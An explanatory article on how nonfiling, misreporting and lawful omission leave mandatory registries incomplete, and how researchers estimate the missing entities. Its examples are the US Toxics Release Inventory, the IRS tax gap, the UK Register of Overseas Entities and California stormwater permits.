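# Nonfiling and misreporting in mandatory registries, and how missing entities are estimated

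## Nonfiling, misreporting and lawful omission

A mandatory registry is an official list that certain people, companies or sites must join by law, usually by filing a form about themselves. Governments keep such registries of companies and their owners, factories that release toxic chemicals, people who owe income tax and, in the European Union, large data centres. Regulators, researchers and journalists then treat the registry as a complete record. It can be wrong because some entities never filed or because others filed false information. It can also be incomplete without anyone breaking the law, since most registries exempt small entities and minor facts.

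Most registries rely on entities to identify themselves. The law sets a threshold, and each entity works out whether it is above the threshold and must file. The agency does not start with a list of who should file. The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI), a public register that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs, is typical. According to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017), a plant must report if it belongs to a listed industry, has at least ten full-time-equivalent employees, and either manufactures or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical or otherwise uses more than 10,000 pounds of one. (Lower thresholds apply to toxic chemicals that persist and build up in living things.) The plant checks each chemical against these thresholds and, for each one it must report, files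 the quantity it released to air, water and land and the most it held on site at any time in the year. If nobody at the plant knows about the law, or someone wrongly calculates that the plant is below the thresholds, the EPA receives nothing, just as it receives nothing from a plant with no duty to report.

Three terms distinguish the possible causes of an absence from the register. *Nonfiling* means that an entity does not register or report at all, although the law requires it to. *Misreporting* means that an entity files but gives false information or leaves out required facts, by error or on purpose. *Lawful omission* means that an entity or a fact is absent because the law does not require anyone to report it. None of these terms depends on motive, which matters for enforcement but not for counting. Nuclear inspectors make much the same distinction between the correctness of a state's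 declaration and its completeness.

Misreporters are much easier to investigate in practice than nonfilers. A misreporter has given the registry a name and an address, so an inspector can go and check, whereas someone has to find a nonfiler first.

### The identity, and two kinds of coverage

Every unit of whatever the registry measures (tonnes, dollars, chips) belongs in exactly one of four places:

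**True total = amount reported + net understatement by filers + amount held by nonfilers + amount outside the law's scope**

Anyone can read the first term off the register, but the other three must be estimated, each by a different method. The second term is the net error in filings, meaning the total that filers understated minus the total they overstated. If one plant reports ten tonnes too few and another reports ten too many, the term is zero even though both filings are false. A site that appears twice in the register counts as an overstatement. The last term includes exempt entities and exempt facts about entities that do file, such as a chemical that a reporting plant uses in small amounts.

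The identity is only bookkeeping, but it prevents a common confusion, because "the register misses 30% of emissions" could describe either widespread lawbreaking or a generous exemption.

Two ratios describe how complete the filing is. The *in-scope population* is every entity that the law requires to file, whether or not anyone has identified it. *Coverage by count* is the number of in-scope filers divided by the in-scope population. *Coverage by weight* is the share of the total quantity, such as emissions, that in-scope filers account for. One register can have higher coverage by count than another but lower coverage by weight. In an invented example, two registers each have an in-scope population of 100 plants that together emit 1,000 tonnes. No plant is exempt, and every plant that files understates its emissions by a tenth.

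| | Register A | Register B |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that file | 60 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| **Coverage by count** | **60%** | **95%** |
| True emissions of filers | 950 tonnes | 600 tonnes |
| **Coverage by weight** | **95%** | **60%** |
| Amount reported | 855 tonnes | 540 tonnes |
| Net understatement by filers | 95 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
| Amount held by nonfilers | 50 tonnes | 400 tonnes |

Register A has low coverage by number of plants, but its 40 missing plants emit just over a tonne each. Finding them all would add 50 tonnes to the register, while correcting the existing filings would add 95. Register B is nearly complete by number of plants, but its five missing plants emit 80 tonnes each. Coverage by number of plants therefore can't be converted into coverage by emissions without knowing how large the missing plants are. High coverage by emissions doesn't guarantee an accurate total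 either. Register A's filers account for 95% of emissions, but the register shows only 855 of the 1,000 tonnes emitted.

Exemptions also affect measured coverage. Suppose that small workshops below the threshold emit a further 200 tonnes. If these are counted, Register A's filers account for 950 of the 1,200 tonnes, so coverage by weight drops to 79% though no plant has changed its behaviour. A measure of how much pollution the register shows should include the exempt tonnes in the denominator, but a measure of whether firms obey the law should exclude them. Either choice is fine if it is explicit.

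Some entities file without having to, so dividing all filings by the in-scope population overstates coverage. If 30 exempt workshops filed voluntarily with Register A, an analyst who included them would count 90 filers and report 90% coverage instead of 60%.

### Hard cases

If a plant reports one chemical to the TRI but leaves out another it was required to report, this is misreporting, and the missing quantity belongs under net understatement. Because TRI thresholds apply to each chemical separately (the list held 595 chemicals and 32 categories in 2017), an analyst could instead treat each plant-and-chemical pair as the unit and count the gap as a missing form. Either convention works if the analyst uses it throughout the calculation. If the plant used less of the second chemical than the threshold, the omission is lawful. The same plant may also be a filer in the TRI and a nonfiler in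 the EPA's separate register of chemical accident plans, so calling a plant a "nonfiler" always requires naming the registry.

A company that files "no beneficial owner" may be lawfully omitting its owners or misreporting. A beneficial owner is the person who ultimately owns or controls a company, and ownership registers usually set a minimum stake. If the law asks only about people with more than 25%, five siblings who each own a fifth of a company can truthfully say that nobody qualifies, provided that none of them controls it in some other way. Leaving out their names is a lawful omission. A man who holds 60% through two shell companies and files the same statement has misreported. The two filings look identical and both raise coverage by count, so a register could reach 100% on that measure while naming hardly any owners.

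A site split into parts is harder to classify because the answer depends on how the law defines an entity. Suppose one owner has three adjoining halls, each using 9,000 pounds of a chemical with a 10,000-pound reporting threshold. If the threshold applies to the whole site, the owner uses 27,000 pounds, and failing to report it is nonfiling. If the threshold applies to each hall separately, the absence is a lawful omission, even if the owner built three halls to avoid reporting. If the threshold applies to the whole site but the owner files for one hall as though it were the whole site, that is misreporting. Where the legal definition is unclear, an estimate should give the result under both readings.

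The measured rate of nonfiling depends on whether late filers are counted. Erard, Langetieg and colleagues (2020), in *Ghosts in the Income Tax Machinery*, estimated that US law required 134.1 million individual income tax returns for 2013, after excluding the many people who earn too little to have to file but do so to claim a refund. Taxpayers filed 118.5 million of the required returns on time and 4.9 million late, and never filed the other 10.8 million. The share of required returns filed was therefore 88.3% at the deadline and about 92% once late returns were included. Roughly a fifth of late filers filed only after a reminder from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. Strictly, nonfiling covers only the 10.8 million returns, which the researchers counted as never filed because they had not arrived within two years of the end of the tax year. For their dollar estimates,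 they allowed four years.

Finally, an entity may seem to be missing because it is registered under another name. Investigators usually look for nonfilers by checking the register against a *candidate list*, a list from another source of entities that may have to file. If the two use different names for the same entity, such as a trading name or a former owner's name, the result is a *false lead*, an entity that looks like a nonfiler but is exempt, closed, a duplicate or already registered under another name. False leads can far outnumber real ones. When the EPA followed up apparent TRI nonfilers from 2011 to 2015, only 4% had actually failed to file, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General. If the owner registered under a false name to avoid recognition, the case is misreporting, because a filing exists but its contents are untrue.

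The IRS's own backlog can also make filers look like nonfilers. *Agencywide Coordination Could Enhance the IRS's Approach to Nonfilers* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS, examined a campaign of letters aimed mainly at high earners who had not filed. It identified 4,918 cases in which the IRS sent a first notice after the return had arrived. Two-thirds of those returns were on paper. In 1,433 cases, IRS staff took more than a year to post the return to the taxpayer's account.

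### The US tax gap

The IRS estimates both kinds of failure in dollars. Its gross tax gap is the tax that people and companies legally owe but do not pay voluntarily and on time. *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024) projects a gap of $696 billion, out of a true liability of $4,635 billion, and splits it as follows.

| Component | Amount | Share of gap | Share of true tax |
|---|---|---|---|
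| Nonfiling: unpaid tax of those who do not file on time | $63 billion | 9% | 1.4% |
| Underreporting: tax understated on timely returns | $539 billion | 77% | 11.6% |
| Underpayment: tax reported on time but not paid on time | $94 billion | 14% | 2.0% |

These are still the latest official figures. The IRS has delayed its update for tax year 2023, and its former chief data officer, Johnson, complains about the delay in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*. The update had still not appeared by 17 November 2026, when EconoTimes published *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* (2026). The $606 billion is the net gap, after late payments and enforcement. Johnson argues that the split matters because each part calls for a different response: outreach for nonfilers, collection tools such as instalment plans for underpayers, and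 better outside reporting, clearer rules or targeted audits for underreporters.

Underpayment is not an error in the register, because the return is correct and only the payment is late. That leaves underreporting and nonfiling. Underreporting is more than eight times as large, so misreporting clearly outweighs nonfiling here, although the ratio somewhat overstates the difference for two reasons.

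The two figures do not cover the same taxes. The nonfiling figure covers individual income tax, self-employment tax and late estate tax returns, while the underreporting figure also includes $44 billion of corporation tax and $40 billion of payroll taxes. The IRS's *Tax Gap Projections Methodology* (2024) states that the agency has no reliable method for estimating the tax of corporations that fail to file. For individual income and self-employment tax alone, underreporting is $452 billion and nonfiling is $62 billion, a ratio of about seven to one.

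The other is that the nonfiling gap measures unpaid tax, whereas a register's completeness depends on what the missing returns would have shown. Many nonfilers have already paid through their employers. Erard and colleagues estimated that nonfilers with a balance due owed $89.5 billion a year in 2011 to 2013 before prepayments and refundable credits. They had prepaid $47.4 billion of it, and the remaining gap was $37.4 billion. If the same proportion held in 2022, the $62 billion nonfiling gap would correspond to roughly $150 billion of tax liability absent from the returns, and misreporting would account for about three times as much as nonfiling. This rough calculation understates nonfiling because it leaves out nonfilers who were due a refund.

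The underreporting figure is also uncertain, partly because it depends on taxpayers reporting as honestly as they did in 2014 to 2016. Auditors also miss some income, so for individual income tax the IRS adds a statistical allowance for undetected income, which makes the final estimates two to four times as large as what examiners found. Dividing the $381 billion of individual underreporting by four, to remove the largest allowance in that range, leaves about $95 billion. That is still well above the $53 billion for individual nonfiling, but not above the nonfiling figure once nonfilers' prepaid tax is added back. This test is extreme, because some undetected income certainly exists, so I would still trust that underreporting is larger than nonfiling, but not the exact ratio.

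Misreporting is so dominant here largely because employers and banks report some kinds of income to the IRS but not others. An employer sends the IRS a form stating each worker's wages and usually withholds tax from the pay, and a bank reports the interest it pays. A taxpayer who enters a lower figure contradicts a document that the IRS already holds. According to the IRS, taxpayers misreport 1% of income where others both report it and withhold tax, 6% where others report it without withholding, and 55% where there is little or no outside reporting. Wages account for only $9 billion of the underreporting gap, while income with little or no outside reporting accounts for $179 billion. Of that $179 billion, sole proprietors outside farming account for $117 billion, which is nearly twice the entire nonfiling gap.

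The same documents reduce nonfiling by helping the IRS identify potential nonfilers. It looks for people who filed last year but not this year, and for people whose employers or banks reported enough income to suggest a duty to file. TIGTA counted 14.7 million potential nonfilers for tax year 2022, up from 8.8 million for 2015. Fewer than 1% of them had incomes of $400,000 or more. Erard and colleagues attributed 63.7% of the 2010 nonfiling gap to the tenth of nonfilers with the largest balances due. Withholding reduces what the rest owe, because their employers have already paid some or all of the tax.

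The IRS estimates nonfiling largely from documents that other people file, so the estimate can miss people whose income leaves no such trace. It also mostly excludes income from illegal activity. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, tried to include business deliberately hidden from the government in *Tax Fraud* (2026), and estimated fraud losses of $116 billion to $304 billion a year. That range spans and overlaps the IRS categories, so it can't simply be added to the $63 billion.

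A registry that relies only on reports from the entities themselves lacks both the cross-check that deters misreporting of wages and the list used to identify nonfilers. The tax figures are no evidence that nonfiling would be as small a problem in such a registry.

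## Counting missing companies by matching one register against another

When a registry has no outside check of its own, another official register can sometimes serve as the candidate list, provided it names nearly everyone who has to file. The UK's Register of Overseas Entities is a well-documented case. It lists foreign companies and other foreign legal bodies that own land in the UK, along with their beneficial owners. Companies House, the UK's company registry, has run it since August 2022. A foreign company can stay off the register by not filing, but the land register should still name the company as the owner of its property.

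The comparison takes five steps:

1. Take the outside list and mark the entities that the law exempts.
2. Clean both lists, so that "ABC Ltd." and "ABC Limited" become the same name. If both registers record a common identifier, such as a company number, use that instead.
3. Match the lists, allowing for small differences in spelling.
4. Sort the unmatched names into nonfilers and false leads. Checking a random sample by hand gives a rough idea of how many registered entities the matching missed.
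5. Read the filings that did match, and classify whatever they leave out as misreporting or lawful omission.

The first four steps amount to a subtraction:

**Nonfilers = unmatched names − exempt entities − outdated entries − registered entities that the matching missed**

The result covers only nonfilers on the outside list. Estimating how many companies are on neither list takes other methods, such as capture–recapture.

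### The first deadline

Foreign owners of UK land had until 31 January 2023 to register. According to Sovereign Group's *40% of UK Overseas Entities have failed to register their beneficial ownership*, the government announced the next day that 19,510 of 32,440 entities had done so, which left 40% missing. In a written answer to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, a minister similarly estimated that 32,000 entities had a duty to register in July 2022 and said that 19,665 had registered by the deadline.

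Much of the shortfall consisted of applications waiting to be processed. UK Parliament's *Progress on the Register of Overseas Entities* (2023), a ministerial statement made the day after the deadline, reported about 5,054 such applications and an estimated 7,000 entities that had not complied. Counting the waiting applications as filed raises the share of entities covered from 61% to 77%. Most owners had also applied late in the registration period. Companies House accepted only 2,609 registrations in the first three months, according to figures on Parallel Parliament. Five weeks after the deadline, Companies House's *Register of Overseas Entities* (2023) put the total at more than 26,000. By late September the total was just over 29,000, and Companies House's *The Register of Overseas Entities* (2023) gave a compliance rate of "around 90%".

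Companies House did not explain the rate, but it probably divided 29,000 by 32,000, which gives 91%. Neither number is quite right for this calculation. The 32,000 was an estimate, and the land records used to identify unregistered owners include companies that have changed their names or no longer exist. The 29,000 included companies that had registered because they were buying or planning to buy land, and so were never among the 32,000. By March 2026 the number registered had reached 33,140, according to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). Dividing that by 32,000 would give a compliance rate of 104%.

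The number of companies required to file was even less certain under the US Corporate Transparency Act. The United States has no national list of companies, so the Treasury had to forecast how many would need to report their owners, and it arrived at about 32.6 million. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the US, which made up nearly all of that total.

### Matching owners to land

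In *Catch me if you can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) did the matching independently. They used an HM Land Registry dataset that names the owners of every title in England and Wales known to have an overseas owner. A title is the legal record of who owns a piece of land, and one title can cover several properties. The dataset held about 94,000 titles, which they estimated covered 152,000 properties. They compared the owners with the 28,897 entities in Companies House's data of 1 August 2023.

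The two datasets shared no identifier, so the researchers matched company names with an algorithm that tolerated small differences. It found no match for 5,500 owners. To estimate nonfiling, they subtracted false positives from that count, using cautious assumptions for the lower estimate and generous ones for the upper.

| | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with no match | 5,500 | 5,500 |
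| Exempt, because they bought before 1999 | −300 | −300 |
| Sold their land but still listed as owners | −800 | 0 |
| Registered, but missed by the matching | −1,100 | −300 |
| **Apparent nonfilers** | **3,300** | **4,900** |
| Share of overseas owners in England and Wales | 12% | 17% |

The study gives the lower estimate as both 3,400 and 3,300, presumably because of rounding. Coverage by count was therefore between 83% and 88%, a little below the official figure of 90% for the whole UK.

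The exemption exists because HM Land Registry did not ask buyers where they were incorporated until 1999, so it has no reliable list of earlier foreign owners. The 300 are owners it happened to identify anyway. They have no duty to register, so their absence is lawful.

Outdated land records can also make a company that filed look like a nonfiler. Suppose that a Jersey company owned a London flat in February 2022 and sold it that autumn. The law still required it to send Companies House a statement about its ownership, and it did, but Companies House left such statements out of its published data. If HM Land Registry had not yet recorded the sale, the company would appear as an owner in one dataset and be absent from the other, just like a company that had ignored the law. Companies House told the researchers that about 800 entities had sold all their land in this way, but the researchers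 did not have the names and could not check how many were still on the land list. The lower estimate assumes that all 800 were still listed, and the upper estimate assumes that none were.

To estimate the number of missed matches, the researchers took a random sample of 100 unmatched owners, excluding pre-1999 purchases, and searched for each by hand. They found 13 on the register. Scaled up to all 5,200 such owners, that gives about 700 missed matches, with a 95% confidence interval of 400 to 1,100. The lower estimate of nonfiling uses the top of that interval. The upper estimate assumes 300 missed matches, which is slightly below the interval, but this makes little difference.

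The true number could still lie outside the range. A company that has changed its name completely is hard to find by hand as well as by algorithm, since the search starts from the old name. Some owners had dissolved without disposing of their land, and the researchers did not know how many. Both problems make nonfiling look more common than it is. Companies House acknowledged in its *Second progress report on the implementation and operation* (2025) that some apparently non-compliant entities may no longer exist, or may have registered under a new name without updating their land records. The algorithm may also have paired some unregistered owners with registered companies of similar name, which would make nonfiling look less common than it is. The manual check would not have found these false matches, because the researchers sampled only owners without a match.

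Some registered entities also match no title on the land list. The study's percentages imply that about 23,000 to 24,000 matched one, so roughly 5,000 did not. About 1,000 registered entities owned land only in Scotland, which the list does not cover. Others owned land only in Northern Ireland, were planning to buy, or had sold their land since registering. Some may be the "missing" owners under other names, but matching by name cannot show how many. A bill then before Parliament required entities to report their title numbers to Companies House, which would let officials match the two registers by number. The government planned to keep those numbers off the public register, so outside researchers would still have to rely on names.

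Nonfilers made up a smaller share of properties than of owners. The 5,500 unmatched owners held about 15,000 properties, a tenth of the total. Advani and colleagues attributed 9,000 to 13,000 of these, or 6–9% of all properties, to companies that had broken the law, and the other 2,000 to 6,000 to missed matches and outdated records. (They put the second group at 4–7% of all properties, but 2,000 to 6,000 is 1–4%.) The apparent nonfilers thus held fewer than three properties each on average, about half the figure for all overseas owners. Weighted by properties, coverage was 91–94%.

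### What the matched filings left out

Most of the properties without a publicly known owner were held by companies that had registered. University of Warwick's *Catch me if you can* (2023), a summary of the study, reports that public ownership information was lacking for 109,000 of the 152,000 properties. For 15,000 of these, the company was missing from the register. For another 39,000, the company had registered but essential information was missing, so even law enforcement agencies did not know the real owners. That leaves about 55,000 properties for which only the authorities had the information.

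Much of this results from the law itself. The table below lists the main gaps Advani and colleagues found in the matched filings. The rows overlap because one company can have several of these gaps.

| What the public register lacks | Properties | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| The people behind a trust, where a registered owner is a trustee | 54,000 | Reported to Companies House but withheld from the public |
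| The people behind a trust, where the overseas company is itself the trustee | 18,000 | Lawful omission |
| Any beneficial owner at all | 10,600 | Lawful omission if nobody holds more than 25% or has control, otherwise misreporting |
| Anyone who benefits, because the filing names only people with control | 7,300 | Lawful omission if nobody else meets the legal test, otherwise misreporting |
| The people behind a company named as owner without any apparent legal basis | 8,000 | Probably misreporting |

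In a trust, a trustee manages property for the benefit of other people. If a trustee owns shares in an overseas company that owns property, the company usually has to tell Companies House who set up the trust and who benefits, though the public sees only the trustee. If the overseas company is itself the trustee, it doesn't have to give this information to the Register of Overseas Entities. For about 17,000 of the 18,000 properties held that way, no part of government had the information.

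Both rules have since loosened a little. Since August 2025 the public has been able to apply for the withheld trust information, although by March 2026 Companies House had received only 27 applications and approved eight. In a letter published by UK Parliament (2026), the government also confirmed that it would extend its separate trust register to all overseas trusts that hold UK land. Many of the lawful omissions would then have to be reported, but on that separate register.

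The government rejected the study. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Property* (2023), a minister called its methodology "highly misleading", saying that the researchers had used their own definition of a beneficial owner and so counted compliant companies as non-compliant. Their definition was stricter than the law's, since they asked who benefits from the property rather than who owns or controls the company. They also counted information as missing if the public couldn't see it. The objection therefore has some force against the figure of 109,000 as a count of lawbreakers, but it doesn't affect the 15,000, because whether a company's name is on the register does not depend on how anyone defines its owner.

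The researchers had also repeated the calculation using the government's own criteria, asking only about the owners of the company and accepting information that any government agency held. Essential information was still missing for 31% of properties. The share of properties with a "missing" owner was thus 71% based on public information, 31% based on information held by the government, and 6–9% counting only failures to register.

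### The register in 2026

Tax Policy Associates' *Who secretly owns Britain?* (2026) repeated the exercise with newer data and published an interactive map of the results. Tax Policy Associates, a UK tax think tank, looked up each owner on HM Land Registry's list and sorted it into one of five groups:

| What the register contains | Share |
|---|---|
| No registration found | 8% |
| Only a foreign company as beneficial owner | 5% |
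| No beneficial owner | 10% |
| Only trustees as beneficial owners | 21% |
| An individual beneficial owner | 56% |

Tax Policy Associates describes these as shares of companies, but they must be shares of ownership entries, in which a company with 50 titles counts 50 times. Its groups add up to about 98,000, which is far more than the number of registered entities. It is closer to the 91,136 properties registered to overseas companies in September, according to *London accounts for 43% of overseas company property titles* (Loc, 2026), and can exceed that number because a title can have several owners. One Singapore firm whose directors went to prison for fraud accounts for more than 1,000 of the 8,162 entries with no registration. Without it, the unregistered share drops to a little over 7%.

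The closest figure from 2023 is the 11,600 titles, about 12% of the total, for which Advani and colleagues matched no owner. Registrations have risen since then, so a fall to 8% is plausible, but the two teams used different matching methods and categories, and Tax Policy Associates warns against comparing the counts directly.

The 8% is also a raw unmatched rate, not adjusted for entries wrongly counted as unregistered. Tax Policy Associates tried to catch changed names and small variations in spelling, but it deliberately left some probable errors in the unregistered group. For example, the land records list "Al Jameel Holding Ltd" as the owner of 14 properties. No such company is on the register, but "Al Jameel Holdings Ltd" is. The map shows the 14 properties as unregistered because the analysts did not want to judge case by case whether similar names belonged to the same company. A looser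 rule could produce false matches. The land records also name a "Bontex & Luis Inc", and the nearest match at Companies House is a UK company, which could not be the foreign owner.

The outside list has gaps as well. Tax Policy Associates found overseas owners that HM Land Registry had put on its list of UK companies by mistake, including one whose name contained the words "incorporated in British Virgin Islands". It thinks no more than 100 owners were misplaced in this way. It was more puzzled by a Panamanian company that bought a £12 million house in Oxfordshire in 1992 and is on neither list of corporate owners, although it has registered with Companies House. The purchase date may explain this, since the list of foreign owners is unreliable for purchases before 1999. The number of other early purchases missing from the list is unknown.

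Nonfiling is now concentrated among older purchases. Of the entries dating from 2022 or earlier, 9% have no registration, compared with only 1% of those from 2025, because a foreign company can no longer register a land purchase without an ID from the overseas register. Over the same period, the share of entries whose owners declared no beneficial owner rose from 9% to 19%. Tax Policy Associates suspects that weak enforcement has encouraged false statements. Alternatively, more of the recent buyers may have been funds with many small investors, which may have no beneficial owner to declare. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the higher filing rate has not made the owners of recently bought land correspondingly easier to identify.

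The unregistered share looks even smaller by value. Tax Policy Associates estimates that unregistered companies hold about £13 billion of property, or 3% of the total, compared with £48 billion where the filing names no beneficial owner and £80 billion where it names only trustees. It calls these figures illustrative, and they are particularly weak for nonfilers because the method applies average prices from 2023–2025 sales to all the properties in a group, and hardly any recent buyers failed to register. The think tank's headline figure of £190 billion for property with undisclosed owners also doesn't match its breakdown, which adds up to £163 billion.

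Neither Companies House's June 2026 progress report nor its *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026), published the same month, gives a compliance rate. Companies House did publish enforcement figures, but they are a poor substitute. By March 2026 it had sent 5,290 warnings for failure to register. Some of the recipients have presumably registered since, and others may have been false leads. It had also issued 445 penalties for failure to register, and had reversed, waived or written off 144 of them. It reverses a penalty that it should not have issued, for instance because the entity was out of scope, and writes off a correct penalty when the entity has since registered or dissolved. Companies House does not report these outcomes separately, so the 144 can't be used to calculate a rate of false leads.

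### Disputed filings

Whether an omission from a filing is lawful or counts as misreporting can depend on how one reads the law, and trusts are the largest example. Tax Policy Associates found 201 professional trustees on the register, of whom 181 had never disclosed an individual behind the trust. It believes most such filings are unlawful, because a company must name anyone with significant influence or control over the activities of a trust that owns it. Typically the person who set up the trust sends the trustees a "letter of wishes". The letter isn't binding, but according to Tax Policy Associates, trustees always follow it in practice. The trust companies it spoke to argue instead that a client who directs what happens to one house has no significant influence over a trust company that manages hundreds.

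The government's February 2026 letter supports the think tank's reading, although it concerns the parallel register of people who control UK companies. According to the letter, a UK company controlled by a trustee must also report any beneficiary with significant influence or control over the trust's activities. The test concerns the trust, so the size of the trust company's other business is irrelevant. Tax Policy Associates relies on its knowledge of the industry to judge how many clients have that degree of influence, and has not inspected the trusts themselves. Most of the 21% of entries that name only trustees may be misreported, but nobody has measured the share.

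The same uncertainty affects companies that declare no owner. Blackstone, a large US investment firm, names its chief executive as the beneficial owner of more than 1,000 properties because he exercises significant influence in practice, while other investment managers in similar positions name nobody. An incorrect filing can be more informative than a correct one. A Jersey company that bought property in Mayfair named a Bermudan company as its beneficial owner, which Tax Policy Associates thinks the rules did not allow. The correct filing would probably have named no one, because that company's group has many shareholders.

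Companies House identified no cases of beneficial ownership non-compliance in 2025 and issued no penalties for it, according to a minister quoted in Parallel Parliament's *Foreign Companies* (2026). He said that a company unable to identify its beneficial owners may give details of its managing officers instead. That makes the form valid, but it doesn't establish that the company has no owner to declare. A UK-regulated professional has to verify the identity of any owner a company names, but as Advani and colleagues point out, nobody has to verify a statement that there is no one to name. The absence of detected cases is therefore very weak evidence that such statements are true. Advani and colleagues recommended checking a random sample of filings, as the UK tax authority does with tax returns, which would produce an actual rate of misreporting.

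## Counting missing facilities in pollution and emissions programmes

The land register supplied a nearly complete list of the companies that had to file with the Register of Overseas Entities. Pollution programmes have no equivalent list, because the duty to report usually depends on what happens inside the plant. For example, the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) covers a firm that cleans metal parts only if it used more than 10,000 pounds of a listed solvent in a year. A business directory might show what the firm does and that it employs 40 people, but not whether it used 9,000 or 11,000 pounds. Anyone counting nonfilers therefore has to estimate both how many facilities exist and what share of them the law covers.

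### From a candidate list to an estimate

The work usually goes as follows:

1. Build a candidate list. Industry codes, which classify businesses by what they make or do, give a broad starting point. Air and wastewater permits add more facilities, as do the inventories of hazardous chemicals that US facilities must send to their local fire departments.
2. Screen the list. Remove duplicates, closed sites and facilities that are clearly exempt, and set aside those that have already filed.
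3. Take a random sample of the rest and find out whether the law covers each one. A phone call is sometimes enough, but other cases need a visit.
4. Scale the result up to the whole list, then allow for facilities that the list misses.

As a formula:

**Nonfilers ≈ candidates that have not filed × share of the sample in scope ÷ share of in-scope facilities that the list contains**

In a hypothetical example, a registry has 600 filers, all of them in scope, and the candidate list contains another 2,000 facilities that have not filed. Investigators visit 200 of the 2,000 and find that 50 should have filed. At that rate, the list contains 500 nonfilers. To test how complete the list is, the investigators look for the 600 known filers on it and find only 450, or 75%. Dividing 500 by 0.75 gives an estimated total of about 670 nonfilers, so the registry's coverage by count is about 47%.

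An analyst who skipped the visits and treated all 2,000 candidates as nonfilers would report coverage of 23%, while one who made the visits but never tested the list would report 55%. Even with both steps, sampling error from using only 200 visits gives a 95% confidence interval for coverage of about 42% to 54%.

The last division is correct only if nonfilers are as likely as filers to be on the list. They are probably less likely, since a firm that has never dealt with the pollution agency may have avoided other agencies too. If the list contained only half of the nonfilers, there would be 1,000 nonfilers and coverage would be 38%. Investigators would not discover this error by making more visits, because they visit only facilities on the list.

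### The Toxics Release Inventory in 1991

In *EPA's Toxic Release Inventory Program*, Peach (1991), a senior GAO official, gave a Senate subcommittee two estimates of how many facilities were missing from the TRI. More than 19,000 facilities had reported for 1988, but the EPA and the states thought that about 30,000 were required to and that at least 10,000 were failing to do so. GAO, which Congress had told to review the programme, collected data from 39 states and estimated that at least 36% of facilities required to report nationwide for 1988 had not done so.

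The two estimates agree closely. If 19,000 filers made up 64% of the in-scope population, that population was about 29,700 and some 10,700 facilities were missing. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, because both drew on information from the states. Peach also did not explain in the testimony how the states had identified their nonreporters or how GAO had extended the results to the other 11 states. Both figures are minimums, and many state officials put the nonreporting rate in their own states higher, in some cases well over 50%. It seems safest to treat two-thirds as the likely upper limit on the share of in-scope facilities that filed.

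Coverage by weight is much less certain. The filers reported 6.2 billion pounds of emissions, an average of about 326,000 pounds each. If 10,000 nonfilers averaged the same amount, they would account for 34% of the combined total. If they averaged a tenth as much, they would account for 5%. Either is possible, because the TRI's thresholds depend on how much of a chemical a plant handles, and a plant can handle a lot while releasing very little.

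By March 1990 the EPA's regional offices had identified 403 nonreporters, about 4% of the 10,000 the agency believed existed. Several regions did not screen adequately for nonreporters, according to Peach. The law also gave the EPA no explicit power to inspect facilities, so it had to rely on inspection powers in other environmental laws. Treating the 403 nonreporters found as the total would have put estimated coverage at about 98%.

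Peach also described pollution that could lawfully go unreported. Only manufacturers had to report, which left out oil and gas extraction, mining, industrial dry cleaning and agriculture. Facilities with fewer than ten full-time employees were exempt even if they emitted as much as larger ones. Federal facilities were also exempt, including about 850 that the EPA had identified as subject to other environmental laws. The chemical list omitted coke oven emissions, which are a known or possible cause of cancer, and most agricultural pesticides. The 36% does not include any of these lawful omissions, and nobody had measured how much pollution they left out.

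Some of these exemptions soon ended. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Toxic Chemicals* (1991), the full report behind Peach's testimony, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to report from 1994 onwards. In November 1994 the EPA added about 300 chemicals to its list of just over 300, and in 1996 it proposed adding industries outside manufacturing. Each change required reports that could previously be omitted lawfully. Such changes can lower coverage by count even as the register grows, because newly covered facilities may not know that they have to file. The 1991 estimate describes a young registry with a narrower scope than today's, so it can't be used as a current rate.

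### Industrial stormwater permits in California

Researchers documented their method more fully for another US programme, which requires industrial facilities to get permits if rain can wash pollutants from their operations into rivers or the sea. The requirement depends partly on whether a facility works or stores materials outdoors, which public databases don't record. About five years after the rules took effect, two linked studies investigated how many Californian facilities had failed to file.

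In *Widespread Failure to Comply with U.S. Storm Water Regulations for Industry*, Duke, Coleman and Masek (1999) compared a commercial business directory with inventories that regional agencies had drawn up for stormwater purposes and with lists that other regulators, such as fire departments and wastewater authorities, used to track compliance. The directory had few facilities in common with the official lists. No single candidate list contained a large proportion of the facilities that had already declared themselves covered by the stormwater rules. Even a list merged from six databases for part of the Los Angeles region contained only 75% of the known facilities.

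Many entries were also wrong. When the researchers checked by telephone and in person, they found correct locations for the following shares of listings:

| Source | Listings with a correct location |
|---|---|
| TRI and the state air pollution agency's register | About 60% |
| Commercial directory | About 65% |
| Fire department and wastewater authority | Over 80% |

A wrong address can make a facility that has filed look like a nonfiler, because its two addresses don't match, or let a real nonfiler escape detection, because the inspector arrives at an empty lot. The local lists were more accurate, possibly because fire and wastewater officials visit the sites on them, though the study did not establish the cause.

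After combining and correcting the sources, Duke and colleagues concluded that the number of potentially covered facilities might be 70% higher in California, and 100% higher in Los Angeles County, than estimates based on US census data. These facilities were in the right kinds of industry, but the researchers had not yet established whether the law covered each one.

For the second part of *Widespread Failure to Comply with U.S. Storm Water Regulations for Industry*, Duke and Shaver (1999) wrote to the operators of about 3,600 facilities that had not filed and asked them to work out whether the storm water rules applied to them. They then assessed several samples of about 200 facilities around Los Angeles themselves, through telephone interviews and site visits. Among manufacturing facilities that appeared to belong to the mandatory categories, about half probably did have to comply, and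 at most half of those had filed.

For every 100 such facilities on the candidate list, about 50 were in scope and no more than 25 had filed. An analyst with only the candidate list would have put coverage at 25% or less, but the facility-level checks raise that upper limit to 50%. The number of potentially covered facilities in Los Angeles County was about twice the census-based estimate, so if half of them were in scope, the two figures would roughly agree. That agreement would be a coincidence, and the one-half rate may not apply outside the manufacturing categories that the researchers sampled.

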